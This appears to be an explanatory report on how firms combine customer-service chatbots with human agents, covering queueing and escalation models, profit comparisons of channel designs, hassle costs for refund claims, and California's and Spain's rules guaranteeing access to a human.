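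The ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for A and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for B, so A comes first. Full effort on A removes 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12 and leaves a workload of 1.03, of which the firm still has to remove 0.03. Full effort on B would remove 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225, so the firm needs 0.03/0.225, or about 13%, of full effort on B.

| Plan | Effort on A | Effort on B | Average effort per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 100% | 13% | 0.74 |
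| Same effort on both | 86% | 86% | 0.86 |
| B first | 83% | 100% | 0.88 |

In this example, the type of request the chatbot resolves more often also has the higher ratio, but this isn't always true. If a chatbot resolves 90% of password resets and each would take an agent two minutes, an attempt saves 1.8 minutes of agent time on average. If it resolves only 30% of billing disputes but each would take an agent 15 minutes, an attempt saves 4.5 minutes. A firm that chose by resolution rate would spend the money on password resets, even though an attempt at a billing dispute saves more time.

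The 13% is a bare minimum because it leaves the human no idle time. To leave the human idle 10% of the time, the firm would have to raise the effort on B to 58%. A small amount of idle time can therefore require a lot of extra AI when the only requests left are ones the chatbot handles badly.

The model also treats the human's wage as a fixed cost. If one person could handle all the requests, the best choice would therefore be to use no AI, even if the chatbot were far cheaper per request. That makes sense for a manager who has to handle today's requests with the existing staff. A firm that is deciding how many people to employ should use the break-even calculation instead.

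Finally, the model assumes that doubling the effort doubles the chance of success, but the first attempt probably achieves more than the fifth. If so, the firm should spread its effort more evenly, moving on to B once further effort on A would save less human time than a first attempt on B.

### Learning the rates from real requests

A firm with a new chatbot doesn't know how often the chatbot will resolve each type of request, and it may not know how long its human agents will take to handle the requests the chatbot can't. Montanari and colleagues propose a policy that estimates both while the firm serves customers.

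For each type of request, the policy records how often the chatbot has succeeded and how often the human has finished a request in one slot. It adds a margin for uncertainty to each rate and uses the raised rates. The margin shrinks as the evidence grows. Suppose a firm with two types plans for 10,000 requests, and the chatbot has resolved 30 of its first 100 requests of one type. If 1,000 requests across both types have arrived by then, the policy uses a success rate of 67%. If the chatbot has resolved 750 out of 2,500 by the end, the policy uses 38%.

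This optimism keeps the firm from giving up on the chatbot too soon. If the chatbot fails its first few attempts at a type of request through bad luck, its average will be near zero, and a policy that relied on that average might never try it on that type again. An optimistic policy keeps trying the chatbot until there are enough failures to rule out bad luck.

When a request arrives, the policy multiplies the chatbot's estimated success rate by the number of requests of that type already waiting for the human, and by a penalty for leaving such a request unfinished. If the result reaches a threshold V, the chatbot works on the request at full effort. Otherwise, the request goes straight to the human's line. The human serves the type with the highest product of penalty, line length and estimated speed.

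The policy never uses partial effort because, when success is proportional to effort, either full effort or no effort always does better. In the example, an effort of 13% on B would mean full effort on about 13% of B requests, when the line for B is long.

Montanari and colleagues prove a limit on what the firm loses by having to learn. With K types and T requests, the expected extra cost, compared with the best policy that knew all the rates from the start, grows no faster than

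K√(T log T).

If the number of requests rises from 10,000 to a million, this limit per request falls to about an eighth of its original value. The backlog also becomes negligible compared with the number of requests that have arrived. Both results hold only if the human would have some spare time if the firm used the chatbot well.

A backlog that is small compared with a million requests can still be a very long line for a customer, though. The model's costs include the chatbot and any requests left unfinished at the end, but not customers' waiting time. The proof sets V at √T, which is 100 for 10,000 requests. In the example with types A and B, using the true rates and the lowest penalties the theory allows, the chatbot would start work on A requests only when about 47 were waiting. At one request a minute, those alone would take the human more than an hour and a half. A real help desk would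 need a much lower V and have to pay for more AI.

In simulations with five invented types of request, the policy did better than three alternatives. The first was the same policy without the optimism. The second always used the chatbot and the third never did, but in both, the human ignored how long each line was when choosing whom to serve. They therefore probably did worse than a sensible firm that always tries its chatbot first would.

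### Escalating less when the human line is long

The policy above uses the chatbot more as the human's line grows. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, reach a similar conclusion for an AI that can deal with any request but sometimes gets it wrong. For each request, the AI produces a risk score between 0 and 1. The firm should escalate the request to a human when

expected cost of an AI error ≥ human's fee + cost of the extra waiting.

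The last term is the shadow price of the human's time, which measures how much one more request delays everyone else in line. It rises as the line grows, because a longer line takes longer to clear and the extra request delays more people. The firm should therefore let the AI keep riskier requests when its human staff are busy.

The advice to transfer a request to an expert sooner when customers are waiting applies to the line for the agent. A line for the expert is a reason for the agent, or the AI, to keep the request.

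A long line for human review can raise the total cost of AI errors, as the settings of a simulation by Wang and Rachev show. An AI error costs an average of 50 times the square of the risk score, and a human review costs 2. If waiting cost nothing, the firm would escalate every request with a score above 0.2, or 66% of requests. AI errors on the rest would cost 0.30 per incoming request. If a long line added 6 to the cost of a review, the firm would escalate only requests with a score above 0.4, or 23%. Errors would then cost 2.17 per incoming request, about seven times as much.

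In customer service, some of those errors would also lead customers to contact the firm again. Suppose the AI keeps 100 extra requests during a busy hour and gets 30 of them wrong, and 20 of those customers contact the firm again. The agents then handle only 80 fewer requests. The model leaves out these repeat contacts. The rule still helps if the customers come back at a quieter time, though having to do so may annoy them.

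### When the AI becomes less reliable

An AI's risk scores can also become inaccurate. For example, a chatbot might keep quoting last month's refund policy as confidently as before. Wang and Rachev call this reliability drift. In their model, the AI switches at random between a normal state and one in which the same score means a higher expected cost.

A higher cost of errors is a reason to escalate more requests. If that cost doubles and waiting costs nothing, the cut-off falls from 0.2 to 0.14. But a firm that expects error costs to stay high also knows that many more requests will soon reach its human staff, which makes their time more valuable and is a reason to escalate less. Wang and Rachev's proof that the firm should lower the cut-off assumes that the rise in error costs outweighs the rise in the value of staff time.

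Their simulation is of content moderation, not customer service. Ten posts arrive each minute for an AI backed by five human reviewers. About every 20 minutes, the AI becomes unreliable for about five minutes.

| How the firm sets the cut-off | Severe errors | Total cost | Average number of posts with reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| By line length and AI reliability | 2.54% | 26.05 | 6.14 |
| By line length only | 4.65% | 27.00 | 5.78 |
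| Fixed | 40.85% | 58.37 | 0.22 |

At face value, tracking the AI's reliability nearly halves severe errors and lowers the total cost by 3.5%. The figures for the fixed cut-off are much less believable. One of the paper's criticisms of that policy is that it builds up huge lines, but an average of 0.22 posts with five reviewers means the reviewers had almost nothing to do because the cut-off was far too high.

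With the paper's settings, a fixed cut-off of 0.3 would send 42% of posts to the reviewers, keep them busy 70% of the time and cost about 23 per minute, which is less than the cost of the supposedly best policy in the table. The simulation is therefore poor evidence of how much a firm would save with a cut-off that varies, although the argument for raising it when the line is long doesn't depend on these numbers.

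Changing the cut-off can't make up for having too few staff. Wang and Rachev prove that if the requests a firm must escalate to meet its safety standard exceed what its staff can handle on average, either the line grows without limit or the firm breaks the standard. If the firm in the simulation requires human review whenever an error would cost more than 2 on average, it has to escalate about 6.8 posts a minute. Five reviewers who each handle 1.2 posts a minute can handle only six in total (the paper mistakenly gives 7.5), so the firm needs a sixth.

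## Choosing between agents only, a chatbot only, and both

Each calculation so far held something fixed, such as the chatbot's success rate or the number of agents. A firm setting up its customer service has to choose these together, because improving either the chatbot or the agent service draws customers away from the other.

Large companies differ widely in how customers can reach them. In September 2023, research assistants for Dada and colleagues searched the help pages of the 100 American companies with the highest revenue. Within three clicks of the home page, 89 offered a phone line, 25 offered live chat and 25 offered a chatbot. A third offered at least two of these, including seven of the ten retailers but only one of the ten energy companies.

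### The firm's problem

In the model of Dada and colleagues, the firm chooses the number of agents k, the rule D for when agents pass requests to experts, and the chatbot's success rate p. If k is zero, there are no agents on the front line, and if p is zero, there is no chatbot. The firm's profit per period is the sum of what the two channels contribute:

agents: requests served × (r − average expert cost) − k × wage

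chatbot: requests served × (r − (1 − p)c) − training cost

Here r is what the firm earns from a request, and c is what an expert costs after a cold transfer. Even a "chatbot-only" firm pays experts to handle the chatbot's failures.

In the paper's numerical example, one potential customer appears in each period and r is 20. An agent's first fix takes six periods and works 70% of the time, and the second takes 15 and always works. The chatbot takes six periods. Experts earn 3.5 per period, and the paper's results imply that they need six periods after a cold transfer. c is therefore 21, so the firm loses 1 on every request that ends in a cold transfer.

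Each customer puts a value between 0 and 100 on service from an agent, and a separate value on service from the chatbot. The customer subtracts the price of 20 and the cost of time from each value. Time costs 1 per period with an agent or chatbot and 2 per period after a cold transfer. The customer then picks the channel with the higher result, or neither. Customers can't wait in line, so a customer who finds the agent busy either uses the chatbot or leaves.

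The number of customers who come depends on how good the service is, which in turn depends on how many come. So Dada and colleagues look for the point where the demand the firm expects matches the demand it gets.

In one example, a firm has three agents and no chatbot, and the agents always make a cold transfer when the first fix fails. The customer's time costs 9.75 on average, including the 30% chance of a transfer. Adding the price brings the total to 29.75, so about 70 of every 100 potential customers would try an agent if one were always free. But agents are often busy, and the risk of a wasted attempt adds 1.15, so 69 try. The firm splits them among the three agents, who are free for only 46% of them. The firm couldn't keep a promise that 60% would get through, because nearly 70 would still try.

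In this example, more than half of the customers who want an agent never reach one. This is very poor service, and many of the model's results about chatbots follow from it.

### What a better chatbot costs

The cost of training the chatbot, spread over its working life, is

a(100p)^b

per period. Because b is greater than 1, the cost is convex, which means that each further percentage point costs more than the last. This matches the experience of BlackBeltHelp's engineers.

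Dada and colleagues use two values for a, 0.00005 and 0.00009, and two for b, 2.6 and 3. With the lower value of each, a chatbot that resolves 30% of requests costs 0.35 per period and one that resolves 60% costs 2.10, six times as much. If b is 3, doubling the success rate multiplies the cost by eight, from 1.35 to 10.80 with the lower a.

The best success rate is the one at which another percentage point costs as much as it brings in. Suppose b is 3, a is 0.00005 and the firm has only a chatbot. At a success rate of 31%, another point costs about 0.14 per period. About 65 of every 100 potential customers use the chatbot, so that point saves about 0.14 in expert fees. At 60%, another point would cost about 0.55 but bring in hardly more than at 31%.

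### Twelve combinations of wages and training costs

The table gives the most profitable design for each combination of training cost and agents' wage. The percentages are the chatbot's success rate.

| Training cost at 30% and at 60% success | Wage 0.5 | Wage 0.9 | Wage 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 and 2.10 | 2 agents, 83% | No agents, 90% | No agents, 90% |
| 0.62 and 3.78 | 3 agents, 52% | 1 agent, 56% | No agents, 59% |
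| 1.35 and 10.80 | 4 agents, 28% | 2 agents, 29% | 1 agent, 29% |
| 2.43 and 19.44 | 7 agents, no chatbot | 2 agents, 21% | 1 agent, 21% |

Eight of the 12 designs use both channels, three use only a chatbot and one uses only agents. In the two designs at the bottom right, the agent makes a cold transfer whenever the first fix fails. In all the other designs with agents, the agents finish every request themselves.

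The profit per request from each channel explains most of the pattern. A chatbot that succeeds 90% of the time costs the firm an average of 2.1 in expert fees, which leaves 17.9 of the 20. An agent who finishes every request takes an average of 10.5 periods on each. At a wage of 0.9, that leaves 10.55, or less if the agent is ever idle. Every customer an agent took from such a chatbot would therefore lower the firm's profit, so the firm employs no agents. At a wage of 0.5, an agent still earns the firm less per request than the chatbot does, but two agents cover their wages by serving customers who don't want a chatbot.

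In the bottom row, a chatbot that succeeds 21% of the time leaves the firm only 3.4 per request before training costs. An agent on the low wage leaves up to 14.75, so the firm hires seven agents and no chatbot. By the paper's formulas, the seven agents earn the firm 3.6 per period, only slightly more than the best mix of agents and chatbot, which would have earned about 3.5.

At the highest wage, an agent's second fix costs 19.5 in wages, nearly as much as the expert's 21, and keeps the agent from serving the next customer for 15 periods. This is why the agents in the bottom right corner transfer customers so quickly.

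The chatbot-only designs still need a lot of expert time. With a chatbot success rate of 59%, 28 of every 100 potential customers reach an expert, enough to keep 1.7 experts busy all the time. Even at 90%, the failures take up nearly half of one expert's time.

The rows of the table can also represent firms of different sizes. Training costs the same however many people use the chatbot, so having 1.8 times as many customers divides the training cost per customer by 1.8. The first and second rows differ only in this cost per customer, as do the third and fourth. If a firm in the second row with medium wages grew by 80%, its best design would change from a mix of agents and a chatbot that resolves 56% to a chatbot alone that resolves 90%.

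### One case step by step

Dada and colleagues work through the case in the third row with medium wages. The profits below are theirs. The customer numbers come from solving their model again with the same settings, which reproduces all six profits.

| Design | Profit per period | Customers served, out of 100 potential customers | Customers passed to an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents who always transfer, no chatbot | 1.70 | 32 | 10 |
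| Chatbot only | 2.11 | 65 | 45 |
| Chatbot and 3 agents who always transfer | 2.40 | 78 | 46 |
| Chatbot and 3 agents who never transfer | 2.70 | 75 | 40 |
| Chatbot and 1 agent who always transfers | 2.76 | 72 | 45 |
| Chatbot and 2 agents who never transfer | **2.82** | 72 | 41 |

"Always" here means after the first fix fails. A firm that starts with three agents, adds a chatbot and changes nothing else earns 41% more. If it also tells its agents to finish every request, profit rises to 2.70. If it then cuts one of the three agents, profit rises to 2.82.

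All the mixed designs with a suitable transfer rule earn nearly the same profit. A firm can therefore keep one agent to compete on cost, or three to offer more personal service, with little loss of profit. The most profitable success rate for the chatbot also stays near 30% in all these designs, because training costs rise so steeply that a few more or fewer users hardly change how much training is worthwhile.

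Moving from agents alone to the best mix of agents and chatbot cuts the number of agents from three to two, but raises the total number of workers from about 3.6 to 4.5 because the firm needs more experts. The chatbot's failures keep 2.5 experts busy, compared with 0.6 for the requests that agents transfer when they work alone. Experts earn almost four times an agent's wage. Of the 14.50 that the firm takes in per period with the best mix, 8.65 goes to experts, 1.80 to agents and 1.22 to the chatbot.

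The chatbot is worth having in this case because it has no capacity limit, so it serves customers whom the agents would have turned away. Each of these customers brings in 20.

### Whether the service gets better

Dada and colleagues conclude that adding a chatbot can raise the quality of service. When a firm has only agents, it does best if they pass difficult requests on quickly and start on the next customer. A chatbot makes speed less important because fewer customers ask for an agent, and those who find the agents busy can use the chatbot. The agents then have time to spend 15 periods on a second fix.

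In a similar example from an earlier version of the paper, the agents switch from cold transfers to warm ones in some situations once the chatbot takes part of the demand. Their better service then draws some chatbot users back to them, which makes further training of the chatbot less worthwhile.

This argument holds for the agents' channel, but most customers in the best mix use the chatbot. Of every 100 potential customers, agents serve 14 and the chatbot serves 58. Of those 58, 41 then go through a cold transfer, meaning they have to start again with an expert. Only ten did before the firm had a chatbot. But the number of people served more than doubles, so whether service is better overall depends mainly on how bad it is to get no service at all.

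According to the paper, profit rises from 2.40 to 2.70 because better service attracts more customers. But in the recalculated case, slightly fewer customers ask for an agent after the change, because the agents are busy more often. By the model's measure, a second fix with the agent is even slightly worse for the customer than a cold transfer (15 compared with 12.5), because it takes so long. The firm gains because it no longer pays experts to finish the agents' requests, and because more of the customers who find the agents busy end up with the chatbot.

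### Letting any free agent take the next customer

Real help desks send each customer to whichever agent is free. In the model, the firm instead assigns each customer to an agent at random, and a customer whose agent is busy can't switch to an idle one. Dada and colleagues chose this because the best rule for one agent would otherwise depend on what all the others were doing, which would make the problem too hard to solve in practice.

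The assumption of random assignment changes the result. Suppose a firm has no chatbot and eight agents, who earn the medium wage and finish every request. Under random assignment, the agents are busy half the time and turn away 45% of the customers who want them. If any free agent can take the next customer, they are busy 73% of the time and turn away only 19%, according to the standard formula for systems without a waiting line (Erlang B). The firm's profit rises from about 0.4 to 4.0 per period.

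That is more than the 2.82 the firm earned with the best mix. Earnings from the mix also rise when agents share the work, but only to about 3.6 with five agents. So in the paper's main worked example, using only agents is the best design once they share customers. They also finish every request without a chatbot to reduce their workload. A busy agent earns about twice as much per request as a chatbot that fails 70% of the time, so the chatbot mostly draws customers away from a more profitable channel.

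A waiting line would help the agents further, since some customers would wait a few minutes instead of leaving. But with the cheapest training, the chatbot-only design earns about 7.0 at the medium wage, well above the most the agents-only design can earn. The result for good, cheap chatbots is therefore much more reliable than the result for mediocre ones.

### Customers who differ

The model also makes a mix look better because it assumes that how much a customer values the chatbot is independent of how much they value an agent. Someone who cares little about getting help from an agent may therefore care a great deal about getting it from a chatbot. In the worked example, 65 to 69 of every 100 potential customers want service when one channel is offered, and 89 do when both are. In reality, a customer with a missing $400 refund will value either channel highly, and one with a trivial question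 will value neither. If the two values moved together, a second channel would attract far fewer new customers.

The earlier version of the paper sets the highest value any customer puts on an agent at 40 and tests 30, 40 and 50 as the highest value for the chatbot. At 30, agents alone earn the most. At 40, using both is best if the chatbot succeeds moderately often, and at 50, the chatbot alone is best if it succeeds often enough. A moderate shift in customers' attitudes can change which of the three designs is best.

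Customers of the same firm may differ in whether they want an agent or a chatbot. *Human Is Gold* (Tatavarthy, Martuza and Thorbjørnsen, 2026) reports three experiments with airline and bank customers. Gold and platinum members reacted worse to a chatbot than basic customers did, although the outcome was the same. An airline could therefore use both, with the airline rather than the customer deciding who gets which, and keep agents for its best customers.

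Retail Insider's *The Limits of Chatbots in Customer Service Today* (2025) argues that sending everyone to a chatbot first may be a mistake, because customers may want a human for some kinds of service and not others. The article describes an analysis of over half a million service conversations at a large North American retailer. It also cites a survey in which 47% of Canadians were comfortable with a company using their purchase history for marketing, but only 9% were comfortable with it using their financial information. That question was about marketing, so it is only indirect evidence about who should handle a billing dispute.

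In the model, all requests are alike, so a chatbot with a 30% success rate is equally likely to fail on any of them. In the break-even calculations, a firm saves more by sending the chatbot only the types of request it handles well. Sorting requests this way makes using both agents and a chatbot more attractive than it is in the model, even where a chatbot for everyone would lose money. Dada and colleagues call this kind of routing a natural next step for their work.

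Finally, customers in the model know how often each channel succeeds and how busy the agents are. If real customers underestimate how often the chatbot succeeds, its training cost will be spread over fewer requests, so the firm should rely more on agents until customers' estimates improve.

### What newer chatbots change

Dada and colleagues considered the top row of their table too optimistic for most firms, because chatbots resolved only 30–40% of inquiries at the time. Intercom now reports 67% for Fin. Even if the true figure is somewhat lower, it doesn't fit the two bottom rows. Training a chatbot to 67% would cost 15 per period in the third row, which is more than a chatbot-only firm would take in, compared with 2.8 in the first row. A firm whose chatbot resolves two thirds of its requests at a profit is probably near the top two rows, where the best design has few front-line agents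 or none.

Most of a chatbot's training now happens before a firm buys it. The vendor's language model can already hold a conversation, so the firm mainly has to supply its own policies and connect its systems. The Mack Institute (2025), a research centre at the Wharton School, explains that a chatbot can look up a firm's documents while it answers, so the firm can update them without changing the model. For example, when a shop extends its return period for the holidays, someone edits a page. This makes a chatbot cheaper to keep up to date.

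The model also assumes no charge per chatbot attempt. If each attempt in the worked example cost 1, a twentieth of what a request earns, the profit from a chatbot alone would fall from 2.11 to about 1.5, below the 1.70 that three agents earn under random assignment. The profit from the best mix would fall to about 2.2.

A firm's size matters less when a vendor charges only for the requests its chatbot resolves. A small firm with little to set up can use the same chatbot as a large one at a similar cost per request. Small firms that would once have employed only agents can therefore add a chatbot for their simplest requests.

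Improving the handover from chatbot to human may have the largest effect. The model allows the chatbot only cold transfers, in which the human gets no context, but systems such as Taobao's already provide some. If a good summary from the chatbot cut the expert's work in the example from six periods to four, the profit from using a chatbot alone would rise from 2.11 to about 5.6. Adding front-line agents would raise it only slightly more, to about 6.0.

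Better handovers also lower the optimal success rate in the chatbot-only design, from 31% to 26%, because each failure costs the firm less. A firm with a weak chatbot might therefore gain more from improving the information the expert sees than from training the chatbot further.

### Planning for reluctant customers

A firm that overestimates how many customers will use its chatbot may invest too much in it and hire too few agents. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?* recommends that firms avoid this by rethinking chatbot investment, staffing and the queue for agents together.

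A simple calculation shows which of the two mistakes is worse. Suppose a firm gets 1,000 requests a day and an agent costs $6 per request, including for those the chatbot fails to resolve. Training the chatbot to a success rate p costs $4,000 × p³ a day. If a share s of customers try the chatbot first, the total daily cost is

6,000(1 − sp) + 4,000p³

and the cheapest success rate is √(s/2). A firm that expects 80% of customers to use the chatbot will train it to 63%. If only 50% do, the best rate would have been 50%.

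The overinvestment itself costs little. The firm spends $5,110 a day, compared with $5,000 if it had guessed the share correctly. But 685 requests a day reach its agents, 38% more than the 496 it planned for. With the staff it hired, the queue will grow until customers give up or try the chatbot after all. The firm can't easily correct this in a week, because it has to recruit and train more agents.

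Customers' reluctance to use a chatbot doesn't always mean the firm should invest less in it. If they avoid it because it might fail, a higher success rate attracts them. In the earlier example with a three-minute wait, a customer who counted each minute after a failure as a minute and a half would try the chatbot only if it resolved at least 58% of requests. A firm with many such customers gains almost nothing by raising the success rate from 40% to 50%, but a great deal by raising it to 60%. It might do best either to train the chatbot well past that point or not to offer one.

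### Other models, and competitors

*Algorithmic gatekeeping*, a model from the business school INSEAD, is about who should decide where a request goes. In the model of Dada and colleagues, customers choose the channel and agents follow the firm's transfer rule. In the INSEAD model, the firm can give the decision to a human gatekeeper, to an algorithm, or to both, with the algorithm screening requests first. Human gatekeepers remain the better choice where uncertainty is high.

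The combined design reduces under-referral, in which a gatekeeper keeps requests that should have gone to an expert, but not over-referral, in which the gatekeeper passes on requests they could have resolved. This is presumably because an algorithm that screens requests first can send a hard one straight to an expert, but can't stop the human gatekeeper from passing on an easy one later. Over-referral is the more expensive mistake for a firm that pays its experts four times what it pays its agents, so adding the algorithm may save such a firm less than expected.

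Both models leave out competition between firms. In the model of Dada and colleagues, a rival can affect the results only through the fixed value customers get if they don't contact the firm, which is zero in the worked example. If a competitor's service raised that value to 10, the three options would rank the same, but the best profit would fall from 1.70 to about 1.5 with agents only, from 2.11 to 1.6 with a chatbot only, and from 2.82 to 2.3 with a mix.

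But a real competitor would also respond. If every other bank sent its customers to a chatbot, a bank with agents who answered quickly could attract people who dislike chatbots, and perhaps charge them more. If the others all had good agents, a bank could compete on price with a chatbot alone. Two firms with the same costs might therefore both be right to choose opposite designs. This could partly explain why the help pages of the largest American companies differ so much, although the differences between retail and energy suggest that the kind of request matters too.

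## Requiring customers to try the chatbot first, and laws that guarantee a human

Some firms make every customer start with the chatbot. This can shorten the line for agents, but it delays people whose requests the chatbot can't resolve. It can also discourage customers from claiming money the firm owes them. California and Spain have passed laws that guarantee access to a human.

### When a compulsory chatbot saves time

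The earlier firm has 100 customers an hour, a chatbot that takes four minutes and resolves half of all requests, and agents who take six minutes. If customers can choose and care only about their own time, the average customer spends eight minutes whether the firm has seven agents or 11. If everyone has to try the chatbot first, only 50 requests an hour reach the agents.

| Agents on duty | Average time with free choice | Average time with a compulsory chatbot |
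|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| 7 | 8.0 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 10 | 8.0 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| 12 | 7.3 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| 13 | 6.6 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| 15 | 6.1 minutes | 7.0 minutes |

Free choice can be slower because a customer who goes straight to an agent takes up six minutes of agents' time, while one who tries the chatbot first takes up three on average. The extra time makes people further back in the line wait longer. According to *Revenue and Social Welfare Maximization in Service Systems* (2026), customers who decide for themselves ignore the congestion they cause for others. With 13 or more agents, there is hardly any line to shorten, so the four minutes with the chatbot are mostly wasted.

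*On the Design of an AI-Human Service System with Strategic Customers* (Yang and Roet-Green, 2026) compares requiring customers to try the chatbot first with letting them choose between the chatbot and a human. INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, circulated the abstract before a talk in June 2026. In the paper's model, customers respond to the waits they expect. At a given level of AI ability, the same design serves more customers whether demand is high or low, so a firm wouldn't need to switch designs during the day. When demand is fairly high, free choice needs a more capable AI than the chatbot-first requirement does to serve as many customers as possible.

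They also find that letting customers choose can make people worse off overall when the AI is fairly capable. The same happens in the example with 12 agents, where free choice is faster on average if the chatbot resolves 40% of requests (7.3 minutes compared with 7.6), but requiring customers to try the chatbot first is faster if it resolves 60% (6.4 compared with 6.7). According to the abstract, the results hold even if some customers are reluctant to use AI.

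### Customers who know the chatbot will fail

So far, the chatbot has been equally likely to fail on every request. Suppose instead that half of the requests are simple and half are hard, that the chatbot resolves 90% of the simple ones and 10% of the hard ones, and that customers know which kind they have. The overall success rate is still 50%, but given a choice, customers with simple requests use the chatbot and those with hard ones go straight to an agent.

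| Agents on duty | Kind of request | Average time with free choice | Average time with a compulsory chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Simple | 4.8 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| 7 | Hard | 7.8 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| 6 | Simple | 5.5 minutes | 5.0 minutes |
| 6 | Hard | 15.4 minutes | 12.6 minutes |

With seven agents, requiring customers to try the chatbot first adds almost two and a half minutes for each customer with a hard request and saves the others about five seconds. With six agents, the requirement saves time for everyone. When customers can choose, six agents are so close to full capacity that removing just five requests an hour cuts the average wait from 9.4 minutes to 3.5. But a seventh agent would help customers with hard requests far more than the requirement does.

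*Queue & AI* (2026) finds a similar threshold in workplaces where people check and correct an AI's work. Suppose one worker spends six minutes on every task and six tasks arrive an hour, at random times. The average wait is 4.5 minutes. An AI reduces 80% of the tasks to a one-minute check but leaves 20% that take 20 minutes to correct. The worker's average time per task falls to 4.8 minutes, but the average wait rises to 7.8 because other tasks get stuck behind the long ones. If nine tasks arrive an hour, the worker is busy enough that the AI shortens the average wait, from 27 minutes to 22. A compulsory chatbot could lengthen waits in the same way if its failures left agents with a few very long cases.

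A firm can make customers describe their problem to a chatbot but let them skip its attempt to solve it. If the chatbot in the example recognised hard requests within 30 seconds and passed them on, those customers would need 8.3 minutes instead of 10.3 when there are seven agents. The firm would then choose the channel, much as it does in Montanari and colleagues' model. Customers may still know better than the chatbot whether they need a person, for instance if they have already tried the obvious fix twice, so the chatbot should also accept a plain request for one.

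### Making refunds harder to claim

These models assume that the firm wants to resolve every request, but a firm that owes a customer a refund may prefer the customer to give up. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) models a firm whose first-level agents have limited authority to pay. A customer who wants more has to bring the claim to a manager, which takes time and patience. Dukes and Zhu call this a hassle cost, and their main result is that a firm can make more profit with such a system.

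*Why is customer service so bad?* (2019) describes a real company that sold language courses. The company used a call centre in India and forbade its first-level agents to pay refunds. These agents could only send a replacement or look up an order. A caller who insisted on a refund had to phone the American headquarters during business hours.

Suppose a firm owes each of 100 customers a $40 refund. Each escalated claim takes $6 of second-level staff time. The amount customers would pay to avoid the hassle is spread evenly from $0 to $80, so the 50 who would pay more than $40 give up.

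| | First level can pay | Only the second level can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Extra staff time | $0 | $300 |
| Customers' hassle | $0 | $1,000 |

The firm saves $1,700, while customers lose $3,000. Of that, $2,000 is unpaid refunds, which the firm keeps, so society as a whole is no richer. The other $1,000 is the hassle for the 50 customers who persist. That hassle and the $300 in staff time are wasted, because the first level could have settled every claim at once.

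People are more likely to abandon small claims than large ones. With the same hassle costs, seven in eight people would abandon a $10 claim, but only one in eight would abandon a $70 claim. Dukes and Zhu point to evidence that women, African Americans and Latinos may have higher hassle costs when dealing with customer service. If so, they would receive less on average for the same complaints.

A compulsory chatbot that can't pay refunds is a first level of this kind. Turning a customer away might cost a firm $6 with an agent but only $0.50 with a chatbot. The firm may not intend to turn customers away. It might stop the chatbot from paying refunds because it worries about mistakes, then see refunds fall and conclude that the chatbot is working well.

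### Reasons to have a second level

The barrier also stops some false claims. Suppose another 40 people say that a parcel never came when it did. If the first level paid everyone, they would get $1,600 in total. If the second level catches half of the false claims it receives, escalating one is worth $20 on average to the person making it. With the same hassle costs, ten of the 40 would escalate and five would succeed, so the firm would pay out $200. Dukes and Zhu include this screening in their model as a second benefit to the firm.

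This is a good reason to check claims but a weaker reason to make honest customers ask twice, since a chatbot with access to the delivery records could check most of these claims within seconds. Hassle is easier to justify when the check itself requires effort from the customer, such as bringing a broken laptop to the shop.

A second level also keeps skilled staff free for the cases that need them. Whether this justifies the hassle depends on whether first-level agents lack knowledge or permission. Agents who don't know how to repair a connection have to pass the customer on. But if they can see that the firm owes the customer $40 and aren't allowed to pay it, they pass the customer on only because of the firm's own rule, which creates work for the second level.

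Reputation limits the abuse where customers can go elsewhere. In the example, the firm saves $1,700 by making 50 people give up, so it loses money overall if doing so costs it more than $34 in future profit per person. Dukes and Zhu think companies with few competitors have less to fear from a bad reputation. They cite a survey in which customers were most frustrated with airlines and with internet, cable and phone companies. Competition might also force a firm to pass on its savings in lower prices. Customers as a group would then get back $1,700 of the $3,000 they lost, and the people who gave up would be subsidising everyone else.

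It is unclear how many firms do this deliberately. Dukes and Zhu looked at incentives in more than a dozen companies and interviewed call-centre managers. But according to the Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'*, they relied on anecdotes and published reports and did not measure customer service across industries themselves. Their work establishes a motive, but a firm may have other reasons for a limited first level.

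### California's right to a human

From 1 January 2027, a California law requires large companies to give customers in the state a way to ask for a human agent. The governor signed it on 28 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the text. The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally and customers whose account address is in California.

During business hours, a customer must be able to ask for an agent through an ordinary command, menu choice or spoken request. The company then has to make a "good faith effort" to do one of two things:

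- connect the customer to an agent within 15 minutes;
- give the customer a specific time within one business day at which an agent will call or connect.

After a customer reaches an agent, the company must also try to keep each hold to 15 minutes and the total wait, including waits for more senior staff, to an hour. It may not present a chatbot as a human, and it must disclose the chatbot if a reasonable person might be misled.

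A chatbot may still answer first, but the company can't make customers try it before they ask for a person. The law doesn't give the human agent any particular powers, and someone who isn't allowed to issue refunds still counts as a customer service agent. The cap on waiting also doesn't stop a company from making customers explain their case twice or send in more documents.

The law's exemptions are broad. They cover free services, lines reserved for business customers, credit reporting agencies, phone and water services that comply with the state's existing service rules, and hospitals' communications about care, bills and insurance. Yet *Customer service chatbots* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), which assessed an earlier version of the law, named healthcare as a field where getting stuck with a chatbot can be especially harmful.

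Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. It's unclear from the text whether each delayed customer counts as a separate violation. If so, delaying 1,000 customers could cost a company nearly $10 million, but if a whole month of delays counts as one violation, the penalty would be trivial for a company of this size. A company has a defence if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to comply with the law, and it isn't liable for emergencies or for unforeseen events beyond its control.

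A stricter early version of the law required a human within five minutes and a process for handling complaints about access, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). Legislators later extended the limit to 15 minutes, dropped the complaints process, and added the good-faith standard and the option of an appointment.

### Rules in Spain, the European Union and Washington

Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service applies to large companies and to providers of basic services such as energy and telecommunications. They have to answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average and connect callers to a person if they ask for one. They can't use a chatbot or an answering machine as their only form of customer service.

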